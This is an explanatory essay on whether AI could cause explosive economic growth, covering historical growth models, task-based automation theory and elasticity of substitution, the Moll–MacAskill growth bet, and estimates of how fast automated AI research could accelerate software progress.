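These figures are less precise than they look. The estimate of two weeks comes from only three past ratios, one of which compares growth among human hunters with the growth of animal brains over hundreds of millions of years. The fit also implies that industry would overtake farming as the main source of growth only in about 2020, with world growth then rising toward 11 percent a year. World output was doubling roughly every 15 years when Hanson wrote, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

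David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, instead fitted a single curve to data from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, the growth rate of world output rises with the size of the economy, and random shocks push it up or down. He estimates that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent (an exponent of 0.55, compared with 1 in Kremer's simple equation). Output in the model still reaches infinity in finite time, with a median date of 2047.

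Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could collapse as well as take off, though he does not expect infinite output. When he adds natural resources that economic activity uses up to his model, the simulated boom ends with output crashing to zero.

The curve fits total output since 10,000 BC fairly well, but growth was faster than the model predicts during the Industrial Revolution and has fallen increasingly short of its predictions since 1960. The model does much worse with income per person, the measure that has grown at 2 percent. When Roodman fits it to incomes in France, which he uses to represent the frontier, the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BC.

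AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that forecasts depend on whether growth follows a smooth curve or a series of distinct modes. If it comes in modes, the present one may last longer than a smooth curve implies, but the next could be much faster.

The data may be too poor to show whether growth accelerated gradually over ten thousand years or rose in a single transition from farming to industry. As far as Garfinkel could tell in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a single transition explains that at least as well as gradual acceleration does. Using population figures up to 1700, he estimates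 that Roodman's exponent is between −0.2 and 0.5, where zero would mean ordinary exponential growth.

He also doubts that new ideas drove most growth in farming societies. Clearing land, acquiring draft animals and spreading existing crops probably contributed more. This objection is more serious than the one about data because, if he is right, the loop would explain little of the growth before modern times.

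Roodman checked whether errors in the old figures mattered. Raising or lowering the earliest ones by a factor of nearly three moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050. But his check shifted all the old figures in the same direction, and separate errors in each could easily create or hide a change in the growth rate.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the smooth curve in a reply to Garfinkel. If the world grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the previous 10,000 years at the same pace. Nobody believes that, so growth must have sped up well before industry. He concedes that this argument depends on the estimate for the year 1. If the world only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise over the earlier period, which isn't so far from the fortyfold rise in Kremer's population figures. Christiano puts more weight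 on the period after 1500, when the records are better and growth seems to have sped up over several centuries.

Garfinkel answered that a transition could take centuries, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave those centuries a one-time boost. He came to see the two accounts as about equally plausible, which seems fair.

More recent work finds both gradual acceleration and distinct steps. Yakovenko's *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* reports that population at first grew exponentially, then gradually faster, with a further acceleration around 1700. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) finds that TFP rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods.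 If this is right, the percentage growth rate of TFP gradually falls between these increases. That would explain part of the slowdown since 1970, and faster growth would require another increase in the yearly amount.

### Whether AI could restart the loop

In 2021, Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, argued that AI could restart the old loop, which had stopped because extra output no longer led to extra people. Output can also pay for computer chips, and if AI systems running on those chips can do the work of people, more output again means more workers. Some of these AI systems would find better chip designs and more efficient software, which would allow still more of them to run. Unlike human populations, AI systems could multiply as fast as factories made chips.

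Davidson's condition is demanding because AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories. Any essential task that still needed a human could hold back the rest. He put the probability of explosive growth this century at 10 percent or more, combining a chance above 30 percent that human-level AI arrives in time with a chance above one in three that explosive growth then follows. The first estimate is more out of date, because AI was far weaker when he made it in 2021. People still disagree about the second, which depends on economics.

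In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated almost exactly that second number. Both assumed an AI able to do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu gave a 65 percent chance that growth would then run at ten times its past rate for at least a decade, and Clancy gave 10 to 20 percent.

Besiroglu argued that big accelerations have happened before, and that several East Asian economies have grown at double-digit rates. He said electricity and computers failed to speed up growth because neither could fully replace a worker, so the supply of workers and inventors still grew only as fast as the population, which biology limits to a few percent a year.

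Clancy replied that people have been handing work to machines for more than a century. Cranes replaced dockworkers and electronic computers replaced people who did calculations by hand, but the displaced workers moved on to other tasks and growth stayed at 2 percent. His simple explanation was that if machines take over 1 percent of innovation tasks each year, freeing people to work on the rest, and each remaining task takes 1 percent more effort than the year before, the two effects cancel and growth stays constant. For growth to explode, automation would have to go much faster or cover every task.

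Besiroglu agreed, and said AI would do exactly this. One system can learn many jobs at once, and investors can buy more computing power far faster than engineers can redesign a factory. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", from clinical trials and professional licences to the time crops take to grow. He also pointed out that a 100-million-fold increase in the computation used to train AI had so far not accelerated economic growth.

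The East Asian examples give Besiroglu only limited support, because those countries were catching up with technology that others had already invented. They do show that an economy can build factories and retrain workers quickly enough to grow by 10 percent a year, but there is no similar precedent for growth of 20 or 30 percent.

History gives us good reason not to assume that growth will stay at 2 percent. Growth has been steady for only a century and a half, and the long lull after antiquity also ended. But we can't predict from the record when growth will next change, or reliably estimate the odds that it will. Even Holden Karnofsky, who had used the accelerating pattern in his own forecasts, calls the past data an ambiguous fit for that pattern in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

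What history implies about AI depends on what caused the acceleration, which is disputed. If the loop between ideas and people drove it, then AI workers who restored that loop should bring the acceleration back. Davidson accepts that history gives much less reason to expect this if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change in how people produced things. His second argument doesn't rely on ancient data. Standard models of modern growth also tend to predict explosive growth once machines can replace human workers, because an economy can then use its own output to make more of everything it needs.

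## How automation raises growth, and why unautomated tasks hold it back

In the models behind that prediction, production is a long list of tasks. Making and selling a car takes design, welding, painting, bookkeeping, advertising and hundreds of other tasks, and the company can give each one to a person or a machine. Automation moves a task from people to machines, as when combine harvesters took over threshing.

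Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe each task with a simple equation:

output of a task = (machine productivity × machines used) + (human productivity × workers used)

Either a machine or a person can do the whole task, so the company uses whichever costs less. As machines improve, the cost of using one falls until it matches the cost of a worker, and the company switches. The switch saves nothing at first because the two costs are equal. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. Suppose a clerk processes an invoice for 10 cents, and a machine that has just reached the same cost gets 4 percent cheaper every year. After twenty years, processing an invoice costs about 4.4 cents by machine, but still 10 cents with a clerk whose pay and skills haven't changed.

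### If machines could do everything

As long as production needs workers, adding more machines brings diminishing returns. A second computer adds less to an accountant's output than the first one did. If machines could do every task, each new batch of machines would supply its own labour. Doubling the machines would double output, and the economy could use the extra output to build still more of them. It would grow at the rate

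growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out each year

Jones and Tonetti assume in their simulations that the economy invests 20 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, and starts with capital worth two and a half years of output, so a dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year. If those figures also held in a fully automated economy, it would grow by 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year, so full automation doesn't guarantee fast growth. But if machines became twice as productive, growth would rise to 11 percent, and if they became four times as productive, to 27 percent. The growth rate would keep rising as machines improved, because a shortage of workers would no longer limit it.

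Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out much of this theory in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They found that growth could explode if AI automated the production of both goods and ideas. But according to a summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, they expected that hard-to-improve parts of the economy would limit growth in practice.

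Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) are more confident that AI able to replace most human labour could speed up growth about tenfold. They give three reasons. More output can pay for more AI workers, which restores the old feedback loop between output and population. The AI workforce could also expand very quickly. And if automation that would once have taken generations happens in a few years, its gains arrive just as fast. They examine nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and conclude that none of them rules out explosive growth. This conclusion supports the plausibility of such growth but doesn't establish how likely it is.

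The argument about compressed automation doesn't require a permanent change in the growth rate. If automation makes an economy ten times richer over 50 years, it adds 4.7 percent a year to growth, but if the same change takes ten years, it adds 26 percent a year. A large, fast, one-time rise in output can therefore look like a growth explosion while it lasts. How large the rise can be depends on how much the tasks still done by humans hold back the rest.

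### Weak links

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When the price of one task falls by 1 percent relative to the others, businesses use about σ percent more of it. If σ is below 1, their use rises by less than the price falls, so they spend a smaller share of their money on that task. Every task is then essential, and total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited.

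Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. Michael Kremer, whose theory of population and ideas explains the long acceleration, also developed an "O-ring" theory of production. According to Conversable Economist, he named it after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Thousands of other parts worked, but their quality could not make up for the failed seals.

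The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5. Total output then behaves like the average speed of a journey with several stages. If one stage takes up 2 percent of the travel time and becomes instantaneous, the journey takes 98 percent as long and the average speed rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent. In symbols, with a fixed weight a for each task,

1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + a₃/Y₃ + …

where Y is total output and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the outputs of the tasks. Each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of total costs. When the output of some tasks becomes unlimited, their terms drop to zero. If those tasks made up a share s of costs, what remains is (1 − s)/Y, so total output is now Y/(1 − s).

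Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2 percent richer. Unlimited output of tasks that account for half of costs would double total output, and with 90 percent of costs it would rise tenfold. For other elasticities, Jones and Tonetti derive the general formula

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies it to several elasticities and shares of costs.

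| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 33% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 7.2 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Most of the gains from automation come from the last tasks to be automated. With σ at 0.5, automating the first 90 percent of costs makes the economy ten times larger, and automating the next 9 percent makes it ten times larger again. Jones therefore argues that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

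The choice of σ matters just as much. Conversable Economist reports Jones's calculation that replacing all cognitive labour, which he counts as half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by only 19 percent. The formula gives that result for σ = 0.2, but at σ = 0.67 the same automation would make the economy four times as large.

These figures leave out an important gain, because the formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed even though displaced workers and equipment could move to them. Suppose that AI took over a third of all costs and that the people and equipment it displaced were just as useful elsewhere. The remaining tasks would then have 50 percent more inputs. With σ at 0.3, total output would be multiplied by 1.19 × 1.5, a rise of about 79 percent instead of 19 percent. The gain would be smaller at first because a programmer needs time to retrain as, say, an electrician,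 but much of this movement could happen over a decade or two. The 19 percent figure is therefore too low as a long-run estimate, even if σ is 0.3.

If some tasks always need people, slow progress on those tasks eventually limits growth in the whole economy. If 5 percent of tasks always needed people, output would still grow 20-fold at σ = 0.5 as machines perfected the other 95 percent. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at their own tasks. This is an extreme form of Baumol's cost disease, which may already have slowed growth since 1970 as the economy shifted toward services.

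Scarce human tasks can also become very well paid. Jones uses radiology as an example in his slides for a May 2026 talk. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and cheaper scan reading makes their other tasks more valuable. A machine that does a taxi driver's whole job makes the driver's work less valuable.

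### How easily tasks replace one another

Economists have not measured σ directly for the economy's full list of tasks, so they start from a related number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. According to Jones and Tonetti, a review of many studies finds an average of 0.3, and two more recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than these estimates. When workers become expensive, businesses use more machines on tasks that machines already do, and they also automate new tasks. This new automation makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ.

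*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that models with faster growth mostly use values of σ between 0.5 and 0.67, which also draw on estimates for capital and labour. If Jones and Tonetti are right, those values are too high. The gap matters because the gains in the table rise quickly with σ.

*AI and explosive growth redux*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, shows what the higher values imply. Epoch's model of AI automation, GATE, uses a σ of about 0.61. In its default simulation, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of useful tasks, and 30 percent a year when it has automated about 50 to 70 percent. Epoch was surprised that such large effects appeared so early, and notes that they depend on the assumed elasticity.

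The history of computers supports a value below 1. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income paid to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If businesses could easily substitute computing for other things, that share would have kept rising as the price of computing collapsed.

This is good evidence about computing as people have used it so far, but it is less informative about AI, because an ordinary computer could not take over most of the tasks around it. An AI system takes over several of these tasks if it also decides what to compute, checks the answer and acts on it. In the model, such a system increases the number of automated tasks without changing σ, so growth can be very fast even with a low elasticity if automation is broad enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model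 by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough.

### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also ask how much automation contributed to American growth in the past. Their equation for TFP, in words, is

TFP growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people)

General improvement includes people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as better management.

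To fill in the equation, they needed to know what share of tasks machines had taken over. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, which of them machines were doing. By its estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people were still doing. That pace hardly changed after 1970, so on these figures a slowdown in automation does not explain the slow period.

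When machines take over some tasks, the same workforce can concentrate on fewer remaining ones, which raises output per worker. With σ at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7 percent contributes about 2.4 percent a year in this way. The relevant measure of labour's productivity grew by only 2.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. General improvement was therefore about −0.1 percent a year, and nearly all of the 1.2 percent annual growth in TFP came from machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. (0.35, capital's average share, times 3.6 is about 1.3.)

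Jones and Tonetti then calculate that at least 87 percent of TFP growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Machines would have done those tasks so well and so cheaply that businesses would have spent almost nothing on them, and further improvements would hardly have mattered.

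The result depends on several assumptions. One is that businesses tend to automate the tasks on which they spend the most labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as chess or long calculations, is often easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are hard for machines. They also assume that inventors would have improved machines just as fast even if nobody could have put those machines to new uses.

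ChatGPT's estimates are a more serious weakness. If the true automation rate was only half of what it reported, general improvement accounts for 1.1 points of the 1.2 percent growth in TFP, and machines improved only 0.1 of a percentage point faster than people. The conclusion about the past would no longer hold. Changing σ matters less, since automation still accounts for at least 57 percent of TFP growth when σ is 0.1. Jones and Tonetti warned in their January draft that their use of ChatGPT was the weakest part of their results. That draft attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to automation that happened after 1950. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half, and the 87 percent figure is from March.

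The theory adds to Clancy's explanation of why growth stayed at 2 percent despite so much automation. Automation raises capital's share of income because machines do more tasks, while improvements to machines lower that share by making those tasks cheaper. Benjamin Jones and X. Liu showed in 2024 that the two forces can balance, so that growth stays steady while automation is still far from complete. Capital's share has risen fairly little, from 35 percent in 1950 to 42 percent in 2023.

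### Two simulated futures

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Part of each year's output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks in both production and research. They assume that λ/β in the idea production function is one-third, the lower of the usual estimates, and that people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year. They run the model with two speeds of machine improvement.

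In the slow simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 percent higher than with constant growth. Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do everything, 3 percent of tasks always need people, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. If automation continues at its old pace, the assumption about the last human tasks therefore has little effect on projected growth this century.

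The fast simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they did in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. As with the equation for world population, the infinite result only shows where the model stops making sense. Jones and Tonetti emphasise that even this explosion takes about 40 years, but those years start in 2020, when the simulated economy was already growing by 4.2 percent a year. The real economy was not growing that fast, so the dates are not forecasts.

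A single number determines which kind of future the model produces. Suppose output rises by 1 percent and stays higher. The economy can then pay for more research, which leads to better machines and more automation, and eventually income per person rises by a further Φ percent (the Greek letter phi). If Φ is below 1, each round of the loop is weaker than the last and growth settles down. If Φ is above 1, each round is stronger and growth explodes. It is roughly

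Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the fast one. The slow simulation's value is so close to the threshold that growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year, although this would take far longer than a century. Small changes in the inputs can push Φ past the threshold. For example, setting σ to 0.5 in the approximate formula, with the other inputs unchanged, raises Φ to about 1.3. The slow simulation therefore gives little reason to think an explosion is impossible, but it shows that one could take a very long time to build up.

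Jones's slides from May have slightly faster versions of both simulations. In the fast one, which he now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the steady doubling of chip density, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, compared with just under 10 percent in the March version. In the slow one, growth still stays at or below 3 percent for decades.

### What the simulations may leave out

Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replied to the January draft, in which output was only 4 percent above its old path by 2040. He accepts the model as a way to measure past automation, but he objects that it contains nothing specific to AI and would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago.

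In the model, every new idea improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey points out that businesses have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where it is most profitable. This is a fair criticism, but scarce, expensive labour has always given inventors a reason to replace it, so the historical automation rate already includes some of this effect.

He also doubts that the idea production function will stay the same. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If AI raised λ/β from one-third to one-half and nothing else in the slow simulation changed, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, well into the range that produces explosive growth. The model also does not separately represent AI that improves AI, which could make progress in AI much faster than in the rest of the economy.

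Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI and not with the human population. That seems right for software and other computer work, but it would do little for nursing or plumbing unless robots also improved. His other suggestion, which may help more with those jobs, is to account for how often people use AI as a partner. Jones and Tonetti assume instead that either a person or a machine does each task. A nurse with good AI advice may get through more of the work that only a nurse can do. If so, human labour would improve faster, and its slow improvement is the main limit on growth in the model. Coey admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

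Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, largely accepts the model but disputes its inputs. He expects robots that can do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He reads Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation as implying that such robots arrive in the 2040s or later. He thinks this disagreement explains nearly all the gap between their forecasts.

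Jones and Tonetti list work that they expect people to keep doing for several decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. He points out that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI's recent advances could affect them much. He also cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which show AI completing longer and longer tasks.

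That is strong evidence about computer work, but McCluskey's forecast also depends on physical work. For that, he relies mainly on the view that the remaining problems are ordinary hardware engineering, along with two research projects on robot dexterity. Jones points instead to self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since a well-known robot race in 2005. Neither argument establishes when general-purpose robots will arrive, and growth theory can't either.

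McCluskey adds that σ stops mattering once humans are no longer the weak links. This is true for human labour, but other scarce inputs would then become the weak links. He expects energy to be one of them, and Conversable Economist mentions land and natural resources, which AI can't create. How much these inputs limited growth would again depend on how easily an economy could substitute other things for them.

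### What double-digit growth would need

Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows double-digit growth within the next 10 to 15 years, and they show that a textbook growth model with reasonable-looking numbers can produce explosive growth. But they argue that such models depend on five assumptions, and they doubt that all five will hold in the real economy.

**Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy.** This depends mainly on progress in AI and robotics, though businesses must also buy the machines and reorganise around them. This is the condition McCluskey and Jones disagree about, and the one most likely to change as the technology improves.

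**For automation to speed up growth, people must keep spending heavily on what machines produce.** If they spend their extra income on things that still need people or scarce physical inputs, most of the economy will continue to grow slowly. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts job growth in a "relational sector" of goods and services that customers value partly because a particular person provided them, such as handmade objects or personal care. Better robots would not remove this limit, because customers would be paying for the human involvement. Whether enough people will want such things is an open economic question.

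**Someone must buy the output, and companies must invest in producing it.** Income that workers lose to automation goes to the owners of the machines, who can spend or invest it, and governments can tax it and pass it on. It is therefore easy to overstate the warning by the writer Martin Ford, quoted by Imas in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, that an economy that automates workers' jobs loses its market because workers are also the customers. Still, owners who already have most of what they want may save much of the money, and companies may hesitate to build factories if they can't see who will buy the goods. The outcome depends far more on economic policy than on AI.

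**One assumption is that AI-driven cyberattacks won't destroy much of the gain.** Whether this holds depends on how capable AI is at attack and defence, so faster AI progress could make it less likely.

**For explosive growth to last for decades, AI must automate research and so make technology improve explosively.** Whether this happens depends partly on AI and partly on experiments, equipment and the other weak links in research. A short boom does not strictly require faster research. With σ at 0.5, automating tasks that account for half of all costs doubles output. If that happened within seven years, it would add about 10 percentage points to annual growth, even if research went no faster than before.

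Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which were agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on explosive growth, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American GDP per person, after inflation, is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Measuring from the peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. AI systems don't count as people, even if official statistics someday include them.

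At odds of four to one, the optimists break even if their chance of winning is 20 percent, so they could accept the bet without thinking explosive growth is likely. They may also value the winnings less in a world where everyone has become much richer, which would make them want better odds than their forecast alone implies. The threshold is so high that they would lose even in a historic boom in which the economy grew 10 percent a year from now until 2033 and roughly doubled in size.

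## What happens when AI does AI research

Moll and Imas's first condition for double-digit growth, fast automation across the whole economy, depends heavily on how quickly AI improves. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of improving AI, so each improvement could speed up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion isn't guaranteed, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or an essential input may run short.

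Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a feedback loop. Better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, since each system can do more of the work and a company can run many copies of it. The larger workforce then builds still better systems, which enlarge it again. The paper focuses on software (algorithms, training data and code) because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of design and factory construction.

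AI systems could form a very large research workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In one test of AI research skills, models used about half a million tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues put the range at 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's systems, and it includes computing power that now serves customers.

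### When progress accelerates

Replacing thousands of researchers with millions would speed up AI research at once. Whether progress would then keep getting faster is a separate question, and the idea production function can answer it. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research work. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, research effort R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R turns g = θ · R^λ · A^(−β) into

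g = constant × A^(λ − β)

Better software enlarges the workforce, which raises growth (the λ), but it also uses up the easier improvements, which lowers growth (the β). Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

r = λ/β > 1

Economists use r for the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles the workforce available for the next round, so the next doubling comes sooner.

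Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so that r is 1.5. Each time A doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and the next doubling takes 13 percent less time. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, r is 0.67 and each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before. The table shows how these small differences add up over ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement in the software, when the first doubling takes 12 months.

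| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 7 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.5 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| All ten | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

With r at 1.5, the equation gives infinitely good software in less than eight years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that a real process could do this only if the time taken by each round of improvement shrank towards zero. If building and testing a new system always took at least a month, AI could still improve faster than exponentially, but its abilities would be finite on any given date. Training runs can currently take three months or more, although companies also improve existing models between runs.

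Ord also points out that the equation describes growth in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. A million copies of a mediocre researcher may still not produce the idea a company needs. Smarter systems could therefore speed up research by more than the equation implies, but nobody has a good way to convert extra intelligence into an equivalent number of extra researchers.

### Estimates of r

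Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing in each field, and compared its growth with gains in how efficiently the software used computing power. Their central estimates, which Chan and colleagues use, run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent ranges stretch from 0.4 to 3.2, and only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

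Counting authors is a rough way to measure research effort, because a discovery in one field often helps another. A more systematic problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the years in the data, and some new algorithms help only on large machines. Part of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the growth in computing power, in which case r would be lower once that growth stopped.

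Chan and colleagues use averages of these estimates, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, to calculate how quickly AI progress could accelerate. Each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

That timetable depends on an implausible λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though duplicated work should keep the increase below twofold. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, a tenfold acceleration takes about three years. The software would also have to improve about a millionfold by then, compared with 360-fold in the original calculation, so it is much more likely to reach some limit first. λ therefore affects how soon anyone would notice an acceleration, although r alone determines whether one happens.

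Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) reaches a median of 1.2 by adjusting an estimate for computer vision.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
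| Researchers no longer get larger machines on which to try new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers any value from 0.4 to 3.6 possible. Most of the adjustments are informed guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. For example, the second row doubles the estimate, and without it the final figure would be about 0.6.

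Forethought's forecast of a dramatic speed-up depends less on r than one might expect. Forethought defines full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It estimates, from surveys of AI researchers and a simple model, that this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. With its median values, each later doubling in software at first takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before.

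Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress will be compressed into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten will. It attributes half of recent progress to software and half to growth in computing power, so software alone would have to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. An eightfold jump in the pace of software progress would be enough if it lasted, even without further acceleration. So three years of progress could still happen in one if r were slightly below 1, although a self-sustaining explosion could not.

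Software can't improve forever, so in Forethought's model r falls as software nears its limit. By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 calculations during a lifetime of learning, while Forethought supposes that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take 10^28. That suggests room for a 10,000-fold improvement just to match human learning. Allowing for better data and learning methods than people have, Forethought guesses that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude in total.

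*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* tries to avoid assuming that AI already does all the research. In its model, AI must take over research tasks quickly enough that the tasks left to people don't become bottlenecks. It must also become able to do more work with each chip, quickly enough that a fixed stock of chips can cover the growing list of tasks.

The model has a separate return for each requirement, and progress accelerates only if both are above 1. The return for taking over new tasks is 3.45, based on the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year while the number of staff at a leading laboratory has grown about 2.4-fold. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. The paper warns against reading that as a probability, but finds that better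 data on efficiency would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together.

### Whether computing power is the limit

AI researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and no more chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results. They could use that time to design better experiments or work out which ones to skip. How much this would help depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power.

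According to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, if the elasticity is above 1, labour can largely replace computing power, and r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of chips eventually limits research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, in which case even a constant number of human researchers could produce one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

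An elasticity of exactly 1 gives a simple correction. Computing power then has a fixed share of the total contribution to research, and only the share that belongs to labour feeds back through the loop. The condition becomes

labour's share × r > 1

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training AI models. At that share, r would have to exceed 3. Equivalently, multiplying Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 by one-third gives 0.4 to 0.6, and they acknowledge that this kind of correction puts all their central estimates below 1. Forethought is much more optimistic about computing power and reduces its estimate by only a quarter to allow for fewer experiments.

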